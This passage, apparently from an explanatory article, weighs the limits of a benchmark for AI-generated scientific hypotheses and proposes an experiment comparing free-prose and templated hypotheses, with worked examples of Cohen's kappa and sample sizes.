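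Some of the errors are small. The benchmark has a 10% tolerance for sizes, so a claim of seven percentage points counts as wrong if the real effect is six, though few scientists would call that a refutation. The structural errors are more serious. Every system struggled with several kinds of claim that medicine depends on. Effects limited to a subgroup, like the one H1 claims, were among the hardest to recover, along with thresholds and Simpson-type reversals.

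In a version of the test with 50 variables and 20 planted effects, HypAgent's F1 rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with ten million. With 100 variables, it fell to 0.45. A study of H1 would have about 8,000 patients, fewer than the number of rows in the smallest of these tables, and hospital records have far more than 100 variables.

The setting is artificial in other ways. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the planted mechanisms and also made the final decision on whether a hypothesis matched one, while every system with a language model ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models from the same company may rate similar effects as plausible, which could raise recall. All the outcomes are yes-or-no variables. Nobody can test H1 this way, because there is no hidden model of lung cancer in which to switch STK11 off.

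OpenHypBench also can't show whether the format helps. Every system's output ended up in the same five parts, so there is no free-text group for comparison. The team kept a planted mechanism only if it fitted the format cleanly, so the benchmark gives no credit for ideas that the five parts can't express and can't measure how much the format leaves out.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies described so far gave the same AI systems the same problems with and without a template, then compared how testable the hypotheses were, how well checkers agreed on them, and how many survived a test. Liu's test of a one-sentence decision rule, Fan and colleagues' comparison of plans with and without a specification, and Wang and colleagues' check on their judge each cover only part of the question.

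The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. A team could have one model propose a hypothesis for each of a set of research problems in three ways: as free prose, as prose with an instruction to be precise and testable, and in a template. The second version matters because a template also shows the model what a good hypothesis contains. If the instruction alone works just as well, the only benefit of the template's fields is that software can process the hypotheses more easily.

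The checkers shouldn't know which version they are reading, because they may favour the one that looks more rigorous. The team could have a second model rewrite the template entries as ordinary paragraphs, and a person could confirm that the rewriting added nothing.

To measure agreement, two checkers would read each hypothesis separately and write down how many claims it makes. They would then see some invented results and decide whether each one supports the hypothesis, refutes it or leaves it open. Raw agreement can mislead here. If both checkers answer "leaves it open" 80% of the time and split the rest evenly, they will agree on 66% of cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

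$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the checkers agree 83% of the time, kappa is (0.83 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.5, halfway between luck and perfect agreement.

This part would take little work. Suppose a template raises the share of hypotheses on which the checkers reach the same verdict from 50% to 70%. By the formula used earlier for H1's sample size, about 90 hypotheses per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For hypotheses about patients, the team could also have two analysts build the cohort, as suggested earlier for checking the population fields.

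Finding out whether more of the hypotheses are true would take much longer. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share that are true, the team would need about 680 hypotheses per version and a separate test for each. The team could not run that many tests for claims like H1, but could in OpenHypBench, where each test is a simulation. Two people, or two different models, would also have to independently translate each free-prose hypothesis into the five parts. Where the translations differ, the prose was ambiguous, so the team would also learn something about checkability.

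The team should also measure a template's drawbacks. It could compare the range of ideas in each version, count the entries the model made up to fill a field, and check whether a "no change" option makes models predict no effect more often than they do now.

One trap in the analysis is easy to fall into. These invented results are for 100 hypotheses of each kind:

| Result | Free prose | Template |
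|---|---|---|
| Too vague to test | 40 | 5 |
| Tested and false | 30 | 50 |
| Tested and true | 30 | 45 |
| Share of tested claims that are true | 50% | 47% |

Judged by the last row, the template did slight harm. But it produced 15 more true claims that someone could confirm and exposed 20 more false ones. In free prose, many of those would have been among the 40 that nobody could test.
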